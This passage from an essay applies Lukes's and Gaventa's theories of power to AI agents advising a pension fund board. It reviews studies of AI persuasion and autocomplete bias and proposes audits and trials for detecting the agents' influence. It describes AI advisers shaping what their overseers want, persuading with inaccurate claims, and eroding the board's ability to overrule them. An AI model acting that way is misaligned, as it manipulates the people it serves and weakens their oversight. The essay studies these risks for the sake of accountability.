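Missing options are also hard to notice when the agents have defined the terms of the decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) points out that AI systems may turn need into a predicted cost, or merit into a score, before anyone makes a final decision. These definitions influence which options look realistic. If the pension fund's agents define risk as how much an asset's price moves from month to month, property will look safe because valuers update its price only occasionally. The auditor could rerun the agents' selection with another reasonable definition and see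 which options reappear. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) makes a related complaint about public agencies, where the human reviewer often appears only at the end of a process already shaped by earlier objectives and constraints. The audit would also measure how often this changes a decision, which neither paper does.

Audits like these are randomised trials and have the same practical problems. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run trials of how AI affects human performance. The solutions they report include shared libraries of standard tasks and evaluation set-ups with version records. Version records would be important in an agency audit because an update to the agents could change which options they drop while the board's procedures stay the same.

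The auditor also has to find out what would happen if the board said no. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise. In the interview, Boudreaux gives the loss of skills as one reason people might be unable to take back control. The agenda-setter model suggests that losing skills would weaken the board well before that point. Suppose the fund's human staff could run a basic computing service for 30 million if the board rejected the agents' budget. While the staff can do this, the agents can get at most 50 million. If the staff leave and nobody else can run the service, rejecting the budget would leave the fund without one, and the agents can get 80 million even though the board has the same votes and veto as before.

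A rehearsal would show whether this had happened. The board could reject the agents' budget for one quarter, with money set aside for emergencies, and ask its human staff to keep the computers running. It should also ask them to write an alternative budget, because the board can make little use of a right to amend the agents' proposal if it has nobody who can work out what 40 million would buy.

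## Consent without grievance in an Appalachian valley

Suppose an auditor has restored every missing option to the pension fund's agenda, and the board still chooses the investments its agents recommend. The board members have read the agents' briefings for years and now sincerely prefer property to bonds. Nobody has outvoted them or hidden an alternative from them, and none of them complains, even in private. Since there is no conflict, open or hidden, Bachrach and Baratz would have told the auditor to presume that the board really agrees.

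Lukes objected in 1974 that this presumption rules out manipulated agreement by definition. People may have no grievance because someone has shaped their wants. They may be unable to imagine an alternative, or may think their position is natural or even ordained by God for their benefit. Lukes considered this the supreme exercise of power because it prevents conflict from arising. He included the partial influence of schools and newspapers as well as the total thought control of dystopian novels. He found good examples in Dahl's own book on New Haven, where Dahl remarked that leaders shape their constituents' preferences as well as respond to them.

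Such cases involve what Lukes called a latent conflict between the interests of the powerful and the real interests of the people they exclude, who may not know the conflict exists. Real interests, in his sense, are roughly what people would want if they could choose for themselves.

### What the observer has to prove

Contented people may be victims of this kind of power or may just be content. To show that power is at work, Lukes required an observer to establish what people would have wanted or done without the suspected power (the relevant counterfactual) and how the powerful party made the difference (the mechanism). The counterfactual is easy to identify in an open dispute. If workers demand higher wages and their employer refuses, we can assume they would otherwise have taken the money. When everyone agrees, the observer needs other evidence.

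Lukes suggested looking at "abnormal times", when the powerful lose some of their control. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci had observed that the Church suffered enormous losses when the French Revolution cut it off from its followers. Lukes added the example of the Czechs in 1968, when their communist government loosened its control. In normal times, an observer can watch what people do when they get a chance to escape a low position. In India, lower castes that grew richer often adopted Brahmin customs in order to rise, which the caste system forbade in theory, even though it could appear to be a hierarchy that everyone in it accepted. Lukes admitted that people who climb a hierarchy may still believe in it. He thought it more telling that many Untouchables converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which preached equality.

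Lukes accepted that evidence like this is indirect and never conclusive. Abnormal times also bring new influences, and someone who changes his mind during a revolution may be following its leaders instead of finding out what he wanted all along.

Removing a suspected influence can also fail to reveal it. Suppose the pension fund's investment agent and its budget agent both write briefings favouring property. The table gives invented results for four boards that started with identical views.

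| Briefings the board reads | Members who favour property |
|---|---|
| Both agents' | 7 of 9 |
| Investment agent's only | 7 of 9 |
| Budget agent's only | 7 of 9 |
| Neither agent's | 3 of 9 |

An auditor who stopped only the budget agent's briefings would see no change and might conclude that they had no influence. By Dahl's measure, neither agent has power over the board's preference while the other is also writing. But either agent's briefings alone are enough to win four extra members for property. Lukes described the general case, without AI agents, and said that each party exercises power in an "operative" sense even though neither makes a difference to the result. To detect such power, the auditor has to stop both sets of briefings at once.

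Lukes did not require the powerful to act deliberately, or even to know what they were doing. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine has power over its customers even if its managers don't know about the danger, because they could have found out. He did not think cigarette companies had exercised this kind of power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. An observer at the pension fund would therefore not need to prove that the agents set out to change the board's mind.

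Lukes said less about how such power develops. The philosopher Daniel Little complains in *Lukes on power* that Lukes's book analyses the word "power" but hardly explains how some groups come to have it over others. One of Little's readers replied that John Gaventa had already explained this in a study of an Appalachian valley.

### The company and the miners

Gaventa had studied with Lukes at Oxford. His book *Power and Powerlessness*, first published in 1980, is about the Clear Fork Valley, in the coal-mining country where Kentucky and Tennessee meet. *Extending Gaventa*, a conference paper about the book, explains that a company called the American Association held most of the valley's land and coal. Its owners were in Britain. The valley's residents were poor, and Gaventa wanted to know why such glaring inequality produced so little protest.

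Gaventa used the area's history to argue against two explanations for the residents' quiet: that they accepted the arrangement as legitimate, and that mountain people were fatalists by culture. In the early 1930s, miners there had fought bitter strikes against the coal operators and lost.

He also compared the valley's miners with miners elsewhere. In the 1969 miners' union election, the reform candidate Joseph Yablonski won more than a third of the national vote but very few votes in the district that included the valley. This suggests that something about the district kept its miners loyal to a corrupt leadership. It is poor evidence that they sincerely admired that leadership, because fraud and intimidation would have produced the same result.

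Finally, Gaventa looked at what happened when the residents gained some resources of their own. In the early 1970s, some residents who had seemed to have no complaints began to organise and challenge the company over its land, taxes and strip mining.

Gaventa argues that the valley stayed quiet for so long because each face of power prepared the way for the next. People who keep losing open fights learn that fighting does them harm, so they stop raising issues they expect to lose. At first this is a calculation, and they might speak up if the odds improved. After enough years, silence becomes a habit that may last even when nobody is threatening them. Their children grow up without seeing anyone challenge the company and get no practice in doing it themselves. People who feel powerless are then more likely to believe what the powerful tell them about why things are as they are. Looking back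 at the study in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2018) wrote that power in its extreme form can lead people to accept and even defend an unjust status quo.

This mechanism is plausible, but it makes the evidence hard to interpret because a silent resident might be at any stage of the process. Lukes quotes the historian Charles Tilly's list of reasons why people comply with those who dominate them: they may be rebelling in secret, getting enough in return, seeking esteem within the system, unaware of their true interests, facing force, or lacking the means to resist. Tilly's last answer was "all of the above", and Lukes agreed. Only people unaware of their interests are clear cases of the third face.

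How quickly residents speak up once the company can no longer punish them is a clue to why they were silent. If they complain immediately, they had a grievance all along and were afraid to voice it. If they work out what they object to only after months of meetings with organisers, fear doesn't fully explain their earlier silence, but the organisers might have given them the grievance.

Gaventa's later account helps somewhat with this problem. He reports that the region's first two big community organisations grew out of activists' research into land ownership, which showed how unequally the land was distributed. The activists were trying to mobilise people, so they were not neutral. But a resident who becomes angry on learning a true fact about land ownership has a better claim to her grievance than one who just repeats what an organiser told her.

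### Whose idea of their interests?

The most common complaint about Lukes is that the observer in his theory replaces other people's values with her own. Polsby made the same complaint about earlier writers in 1963, arguing that an analyst who can assign real interests to a class can accuse its members of false consciousness whenever they disagree with her. Social Theory Applied's *Social Theory and the Problem of Power* (2013) cites David West's similar criticism that Lukes does not escape the "paradox of emancipation", in which people who set out to free others end up justifying paternalistic interference in their lives.

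Lukes had tried to prevent this in 1974. He wrote that the person under someone's power, not the person exercising it, has to identify her own real interests. She has to do so with relative autonomy and independently of that power, for instance by taking part in democratic politics. An observer who says the miners have a real interest in controlling their land is therefore making a prediction that the miners can refute. If they gain their independence, learn the facts and still prefer to leave the land with the company, the observer was wrong.

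The 1974 answer is better than the one Lukes gives in *When and how is power visible in politics?* (Randeria and Lukes 2021), an interview transcript. He admits there that talk of real interests sounds patronising and has caused him more trouble than anything else in the book. He says he usually asks his critics whether they really believe that nobody is ever misled about their interests. They presumably don't, but that doesn't help an observer recognise a particular case. The earlier answer does, although the observer still has to judge how much independence is enough and may have to wait years for it.

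Followers of the French philosopher Michel Foucault raise a more basic difficulty. If power forms the people it acts on, as his earlier work seems to imply, nobody has any wants that power has not shaped. Lukes replies in the interview that power can't be studied if it is everywhere, and that it has to belong to some agent. He notes that Foucault later moved away from his earlier view. An observer can't find out what the pension board would want free of all influence, but she can avoid much of the problem by asking what it would want without these particular agents, which she may be able to find out.

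The observer also has to consider what people would give up, as Baldwin objected in discussing jobs and clean air in Gary. Lukes had avoided this problem in 1974 by assuming that pollution controls would not cause unemployment.

In the 2005 edition, Lukes conceded that he had been wrong to treat each person's interests as unified. People have different kinds of interests, which can conflict, so a steelworker may have a real interest in both his wages and his health. Evidence that the smoke harms him is therefore not enough to show that he has been misled. The observer has to show that his choice depends on a false belief that someone else helped to create, or that the company has unnecessarily made him choose between his wages and his health.

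Lukes also gave up his original definition, that A exercises power over B when A affects B contrary to B's interests. He now described power as a capacity that its holder may never use, and accepted that people can use it to help others, as parents and teachers do. The 1974 book was actually about domination, which he now called only one kind of power.

Influence alone is not domination. Lukes quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor's observation that we generally come to like the foods our culture fed us as children. If we called that domination, the word would lose its usefulness. In Lukes's account, domination leaves people less free to live by their own nature and judgment. He admits that reasonable people disagree about what this means. On one common view, for example, people are free if nobody stops them from doing what they prefer, however they came to prefer it.

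Baldwin would go further and leave interests out of the definition of power altogether. He cites Dahl's argument that if we define power and interests separately, we can still say everything we want about how they are connected. An observer applying the preference test should follow this advice. She can first find out whether the agents changed what the board wants, and only then ask whether the change was good for the board or the pensioners. Critics of paternalism have strong reason to object to hasty answers to the second question, but much less reason to object to the first, which an observer can answer without knowing anyone's real interests.

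### Dissent in private

James Scott, a political scientist who studied peasant resistance, doubted that the powerless are as convinced as they look. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) he argued that slaves, serfs and Untouchables flattered their masters in public because it was dangerous not to, but spoke differently among themselves, in slave quarters or taverns. They also criticised their masters in public, disguising the criticism in jokes, songs and rumours. Historians rely mostly on the public record, which both sides had reasons to falsify, so they can easily mistake a performance for consent.

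Scott distinguished a "thick" version of false consciousness, in which the powerless come to believe in the values that justify their position, from a "thin" version, in which they merely come to see that position as inevitable. He rejected both for the societies he studied. Slaves and peasants imagined a world without masters, or one in which they were the masters, and they rebelled fairly often. Since they almost always lost, Scott thought scholars should explain why the powerless so often overestimated their chances, rather than why they gave up hope.

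Lukes replied that Scott had chosen the cases most favourable to his argument, largely slavery, serfdom, caste and prisons, where force is plain to see. Scott thought that heavy coercion makes people less likely to comply willingly. If so, sincere acceptance should be more common where power is gentler and inequality harder to see. Lukes also criticised Scott's habit of reading obedience as a tactic without direct evidence of what people thought. Someone who always does this will never find consent. People can also pretend and believe at the same time, or begin by pretending and gradually come to believe.

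Lukes is right that Scott's evidence does not rule out the third face elsewhere. But his own example of Czechoslovakia supports Scott more than he seems to notice. In the 2021 interview he recalls that when he visited Eastern Europe in the 1970s and 1980s, he could not find anyone who believed in the system, though people knew how to behave to survive. If that was already true of many Czechs in 1968, their behaviour that year would show that they had been pretending to agree, but not that anyone had shaped their wants.

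Scott accepted that Gaventa's study supports both the thick and the thin version, and Gaventa calls Scott's criticism one of the most useful he received. Gaventa agrees that asking why people are quiet can lead a researcher to overlook resistance, and his 2018 account of the valley gives an example. When he first worked there, many homes had pictures of Presidents Kennedy and Roosevelt on the walls. In 2016, about 80 per cent of voters in the four counties that include the valley chose Donald Trump. In the decades between, local groups fought destructive mining and unequal taxes and set up community land trusts. Someone who looked only at the 2016 vote might miss this work and conclude that the area had stopped resisting the powerful.

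The election result also doesn't show that these voters were mistaken about their interests. Gaventa mentions rival explanations based on economic insecurity, the psychology of growing up in such communities, and anger at losing land to companies and government projects. Whichever is correct, an observer who infers people's wishes from one kind of behaviour can miss what they are doing elsewhere.

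### When the person at the top accepts

The miners were at the bottom of a hierarchy, while people who command AI agents are formally at the top. The pension fund's board can dismiss its agents, and board members don't depend on the agents for their homes or wages. If the agents have shaped what the board wants, the board is like a king influenced by a trusted minister. Lukes and Gaventa did not apply their arguments to this situation, and only some of those arguments fit it.

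Gaventa's path from defeat to acceptance fits the board poorly because the board has not lost a series of fights, but something similar could happen without any. Suppose a board member tries to check an investment analysis, gets lost on page 40 and approves it anyway. After a few such attempts she stops checking. Members who join later may never learn that the board used to check, and may regard following the agents' analysis as what a responsible board does. Like the miners' children, they have lost the practice of judging for themselves, though nobody has threatened or defeated them.

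Scott's objection is also weaker here, since a superior has less reason than a slave to hide her opinions from those below her. She may still hide them from her equals if she fears she is the only one who finds the briefings confusing. An observer should therefore interview board members separately, where the agents can't listen. If they complain in private, they have a hidden grievance and the observer can use the agenda test. If they are as enthusiastic in private as in public, the observer needs the preference test.

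The board is worse placed than the miners in one respect. Residents could see the land that strip mining destroyed, whatever the company told them. The board members know the fund almost entirely through the agents' reports, so their own experience is less likely to contradict those reports.

Lukes's two requirements apply to the board with little change. The observer has to establish what its members would have wanted without the agents, and how the agents changed what they wanted. She can test this without waiting for a revolution by having other analysts brief some of the members. If those members come to prefer bonds, the analysts may simply have replaced the agents in shaping what the board wants, so she could use several sets of analysts with different leanings. If each group of members ends up agreeing with its own analysts, the board's preference depends on who briefs it, and whoever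 chooses the briefers has a good deal of power. If most members still favour property after hearing the rival advisers argue and questioning them at length, the observer has little reason to say that the agents misled them.

The agents might also have changed the board's mind by giving it good reasons. Lukes could not decide whether rational persuasion is a form of power, because the persuader causes someone to think differently, but that person accepts the reasons freely. The observer can at least test whether the board agrees because the reasons are good. With no money at stake, she could give some members a sound briefing in favour of property and others a version with a serious error in the argument, then correct the error afterwards. If both briefings persuade the same share of members, the quality of the reasons has little to do with the board's agreement.

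## Whether AI advisers shape the wishes of the people they serve

Researchers have run large experiments on how much a conversation with an AI system changes people's policy views, choice of candidate and charitable giving. Others have looked for signs of the same influence in everyday use. Participants in a typical experiment have only one or a few conversations, while the pension fund's board hears from its agents for years.

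### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest evidence, from four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software randomly matched participants with an AI model or a human, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted people's ratings compared with the control conversation, and how much further the AI models shifted them.

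| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for another eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only one point, which could have been chance.

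The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write about 55 words per message and take about 92 seconds, instead of its usual 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, so its lead seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. The information did not have to be true to persuade people, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate.

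In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by 21p.

Most of this influence faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the proposals again. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much the participants gave.

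By these figures, an AI adviser's power depends on whom it replaces. It shifts a person's view by about 13 points if she would otherwise have talked to nobody about the proposal, but the difference is less than 5 points if she would otherwise have talked to an elite debater arguing the same side. The persuaders were strangers to the participants, so a colleague whom a board member has trusted for years might do better than the debaters did.

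### Chatbots and voters

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier and much larger experiments, in which 19 models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate change in their opinions. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence raised its average persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while giving it personal information about the participant added less than one point.

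Training also made models more persuasive. The researchers built a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose among at least 12 drafts at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as that of a much larger commercial model. The methods that increased persuasion also made the models less accurate.

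In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports the American results, from over 2,300 people who talked for about six minutes. Harris supporters moved almost four points towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris one. Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai's commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

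### Finishing the writer's sentence

The voters in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). But a writing assistant can influence people who think they are only getting help with their prose. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant that favoured one answer. The assistant's leaning affected what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

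In a larger study of the same kind, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, 2,582 people in two experiments wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons while an AI assistant suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most of them did not notice its influence. An earlier version of the study is *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024).

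Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift in their opinions. The suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people partly persuading themselves of views they help to write. That does not easily explain another result, reported by Particle.news, that people's opinions shifted even when they did not accept the suggested text. Perhaps reading a suggestion and rejecting it is enough to change what a writer thinks about next.

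These assistants were biased on purpose. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people form ideas while writing with such an assistant, treats deliberate bias as an extreme case that makes the process easier to observe. It adds that even models that seem neutral have political and moral leanings, and that any assistant must choose which examples and arguments to offer. An agent might therefore influence a pension board member who lets it complete her own memo about property, even if she skips every briefing.

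### What Claude's users hand over

Experiments with assigned opinions cannot show how often assistants influence people in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude over one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Transcripts rarely reveal what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each kind of harm:

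- Reality distortion potential, as when Claude confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against him.
- Value judgement distortion potential, as when a user relies on Claude to say who is right or whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion potential, as when a user has Claude write every message to a partner and sends them unchanged.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each appeared in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent of those on software. The researchers also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and personal vulnerability.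 As each became more severe, the potential for distortion generally rose.

In 0.048 per cent of conversations, there was evidence that users had adopted false beliefs, and some of them had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018 per cent, there was evidence that users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message drafted by Claude that they later regretted. Some said, "It wasn't me." The researchers found no case in which Claude had distorted someone's values, but they could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. A person whose values an assistant has successfully changed has no reason to complain, so the absence of such cases is weak evidence about whether AI advisers exercise the third face of power.

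Users often asked for this kind of help. They also gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Among rated conversations, such cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who left ratings had changed.

Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and Claude itself did the classifying. More than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels, from none to severe. The rates are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates for one company's product.

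### Six habits of an assistant

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assistants in *HumanAgencyBench* with imaginary users instead of real ones. They define human agency as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately by acting in her environment, and chose six habits in an assistant that they think support it. One AI model wrote 500 user messages for each habit, and another scored the assistants' replies out of ten, deducting points for faults. The table gives the average over the 25 models tested.

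| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Respecting a user's unusual values | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Pointing out a false statement in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage Learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declining to act as, say, a boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |
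| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asking for missing information before answering | 24.2% |

The Avoid Value Manipulation test is closest to the preference test. An imaginary user has to weigh something odd that she cares about, such as palindromes, against something conventional, such as money. The assistant loses points if it steers her towards the conventional choice. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest here, at 25.1 per cent, while Meta's scored 56.2 per cent. An assistant might also steer someone who accepts a smaller pension to keep her savings out of arms companies, but the test can't show that it would, because many people share her reason and the test uses odd ones.

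Newer models did not consistently do better. Four of the newest scored between 62 and 81 per cent on asking clarifying questions, which 12 older models almost never did. But on social boundaries, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5 per cent and the later Claude 4 Sonnet 12.7 per cent.

The published scores cover models only up to the summer of 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus. On a separate benchmark released in October 2026, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, models scored relatively low on user agency and cognition, particularly for intruding on users' own planning. It uses different measures, so it can't show whether models have improved since the earlier tests.

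People disagree about what should earn a good score. When 468 people rated some of the replies, their agreement with one another was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge's agreement with their average was higher, at 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. The benchmark can identify habits through which an assistant might shape what people want, which helps with the mechanism Lukes asked for, but it provides no evidence about what anyone would have wanted without the assistant.

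### When persuasion becomes the third face

None of these researchers set out to detect the third face of power, and most persuasion is not an example of it. Three conditions separate the two:

1. The change in what people want lasts.
2. They would not want it if they had had fair information, meaning accurate arguments from each side and a chance to question them.
3. The change serves the AI or whoever directs it.

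The condition about fair information excludes an adviser who wins people over with good reasons. It also lets the people who were persuaded make the judgment, which answers much of the complaint about paternalism. The last condition excludes mistakes that benefit nobody. Lukes did not list these conditions, and they are stricter than his 1974 definition, which required only that the influence go against people's interests.

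| Study | Does the change last? | Would it survive fair information? | Whom does it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 1.9 of 12.9 points left after 5 to 10 months | Not tested | Researchers assigned the positions |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 36–42% left after a month, for GPT-4o | Not tested | Researchers assigned the positions |
| Lin and colleagues | About a third left after a month | Not tested | Researchers assigned the candidates |
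| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Measured only after the task | Warnings failed, but a warning is not the other side's case | Researchers chose the bias |
| Sharma and colleagues | Each conversation rated on its own | Some users regretted acting on advice | Not tested |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | No human users | No human users | Not tested |

The persuasion experiments test only whether the change lasts, and only after one or a few conversations. A constantly available adviser can renew an effect before it fades. Suppose each monthly briefing moves a board member 10 points towards property, and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. The effect is 10 points after one briefing, 14 after two and 15.6 after three, and it levels off at about 16.7. If the briefings then stop, only about 1 point is left three months later. The 40 per cent is close to what remained a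 month after conversations with GPT-4o, but nobody has shown that repeated effects add up in this way. If they do, the board's preference for property could look settled for years while still depending on continued briefings.

A brief change can also matter if people act before it fades. The charity kept the extra 21p per person that the AI had raised, even though the AI had no detectable effect on later gifts. This effect is closer to the first face of power than the third, since the AI affected one decision without leaving people with different wishes. Similarly, a pension board that signs a 20-year lease the day after a briefing is bound by the lease even if the briefing's influence soon fades.

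The experiments give reason to suspect that some changes of opinion would not have lasted if participants had been given fair information, but they do not show it. If inaccurate claims persuade about as well as accurate ones, some participants presumably changed their minds because of something false. The researchers did not correct the false claims and measure the change again. The follow-up ten months later was a rough substitute, because participants could have heard other arguments by then, but they could also have forgotten the conversation.

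The experiments provide the least evidence about whom the change serves, because a model that argues for a policy on a researcher's instructions is not pursuing an aim of its own. Sharma and colleagues came closer to this question when they examined a model that Anthropic uses in training to predict which replies people prefer. They used 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement, and found that picking the replies this model rated highest did not much change how often Claude did so. This is some evidence that this part of the training does not push strongly towards dependence, though it also does little to prevent it.

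### A trial that could meet all three conditions

A preference test needs to combine features that these studies used separately. A board of nine is too small for a trial, so suppose a regulator recruits 900 trustees from many pension funds and asks them to make practice decisions with no money at stake. Before receiving any advice, each trustee records whether she prefers property to bonds, because people who do not notice an influence cannot report it afterwards.

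The regulator then assigns the trustees by lot to three groups. For six months, 300 trustees get advice from AI agents that favour property, another 300 get advice from human advisers, and the rest hear rival advisers argue for property and for bonds. All advice then stops for three months. Finally, all the trustees attend a hearing where both sides present their case. The table gives invented percentages of trustees who prefer property.

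| Stage | AI agents | Human advisers | Both sides from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| After six months of advice | 70 | 45 | 44 |
| Three months after advice stops | 62 | 44 | 44 |
| After the hearing | 46 | 44 | 44 |

Support for property rose by 30 points among the trustees with AI agents. It also rose by 5 points among those with human advisers, perhaps because property prices went up, so replacing human advisers with agents made a difference of 25 points. Three months after the advice stopped, 18 of those points remained, so most of the preference the agents had produced did not depend on constant reminders. After the trustees received fair information at the hearing, only 2 points remained.

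If support for property had also reached 70 per cent among trustees who heard both sides from the start, the agents would only have persuaded people of what fair information supports. If trustees with AI agents had stayed at 62 per cent even after the hearing, while those who heard both sides from the start stayed at 44, that would be stronger evidence of power, because the agents' influence would have persisted after the trustees heard both sides. But someone who looked only at the hearing might conclude that the trustees had considered both sides and still preferred property.

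People are swayed by the number of claims they hear and can't easily tell which are false, so an advocate who makes 37 claims will probably beat one who makes 12. To keep the hearing fair, the regulator should allow both sides the same number of claims and have outsiders check them. The regulator also has to decide which sides to invite, and could leave out an option just as the agents could.

The regulator can test whom the change serves by varying which investment earns the operator a fee. It could tell half of the agents that their operator earns a fee on property, and the other half that it earns the same fee on bonds. If the agents favour whichever investment earns the fee and the trustees follow their advice, the change serves whoever collects the fee. If both halves still move trustees towards property, something other than the fee explains the agents' leaning, and an operator that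 does earn fees on property may be lucky in Barry's sense.

### Once everyone has an AI adviser

All of this requires people whom the agents have not already influenced. Hackenburg and colleagues had to disable copying and pasting in their study's conversations so that the human persuaders could not send text written by AI. They also note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Keeping human advisers and their clients away from AI for six months would be much harder.

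Even partial exposure in the comparison group makes a trial understate an adviser's effect. Suppose an AI adviser moves people by 25 points, but 60 per cent of the comparison group quietly consult the same model. The comparison group then moves by 15 points, and the trial shows an effect of only 10. If every trustee has used the model for years, support for property may already stand at 65 per cent when the trial begins. Giving some of them more of the same advice would then change almost nothing, and the regulator might conclude that the agents had no influence.

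Comparing two AI advisers does not solve this problem. If both favour property because their makers trained them on similar texts, the trial will show no difference between them, even if each has greatly changed people's preferences. Advisers with opposite leanings would show how easily trustees change their minds, but not what the trustees would prefer without AI advice.

Withdrawing the advisers is also less informative once everyone depends on them. Trustees who stop receiving briefings still talk to colleagues who get them, and read newspapers whose writers use the same models. Some may no longer be able to compare property with bonds unaided, so their answers would reflect confusion as well as their own wishes. The few people who have always refused to use AI can't represent everyone else, because whatever made them refuse may also affect what they want from a pension.

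Records from before the agents arrived would help for a while, but a survey of trustees from 2020 shows what they wanted then, and interest rates, property prices and the trustees themselves have changed since. A regulator that wants a better comparison has to arrange it before every fund has agents, for example by drawing lots to decide the order in which funds may adopt them. Until the last fund adopts them, the funds still waiting would show what boards want without agents of their own.

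## Whether the power belongs to the AI, its makers or no one

Suppose a trial shows that the pension fund's AI agents led the board to prefer property, and that the board drops this preference after a fair hearing. The board's authority over investments is then hollow, but the agents are not necessarily in charge. The company that trained the model may have wanted its customers to buy property, or the contractor who set up the agents may have told them to recommend it. Or nobody may have wanted this result, and the model may have picked up a leaning towards property from its training texts.

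### Lukes on machines

Lukes thinks that only people can hold social power. In his 2025 preface to *Power: A Radical View*, which Circus Bazaar published, he writes that we attribute social power to individual or collective agents, and not to structures or to "machines or algorithms". In the broadest sense, anything that can produce effects has power, including a horse or an electric current, but social power is the capacity to secure other people's compliance. Lukes ties it to agents because we hold the powerful responsible and assume that their power advances their interests. He declines to predict how AI will affect power, but observes that it favours people who have the expertise to use it.

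Lukes supports this view with an argument from *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which calls it "fundamentally misconceived" to discuss large models as intelligent agents. The paper argues that these models are a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, much as print, markets and bureaucracies are. In Lukes's summary, an intelligent agent can tell truth from falsity, revise its picture of the world in light of new evidence, and develop new goals and act on them, whereas large models only extract patterns from what humans have produced and reconstruct it. Lukes adds that they cannot distinguish what is moral from what is merely customary. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) repeats that it is a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

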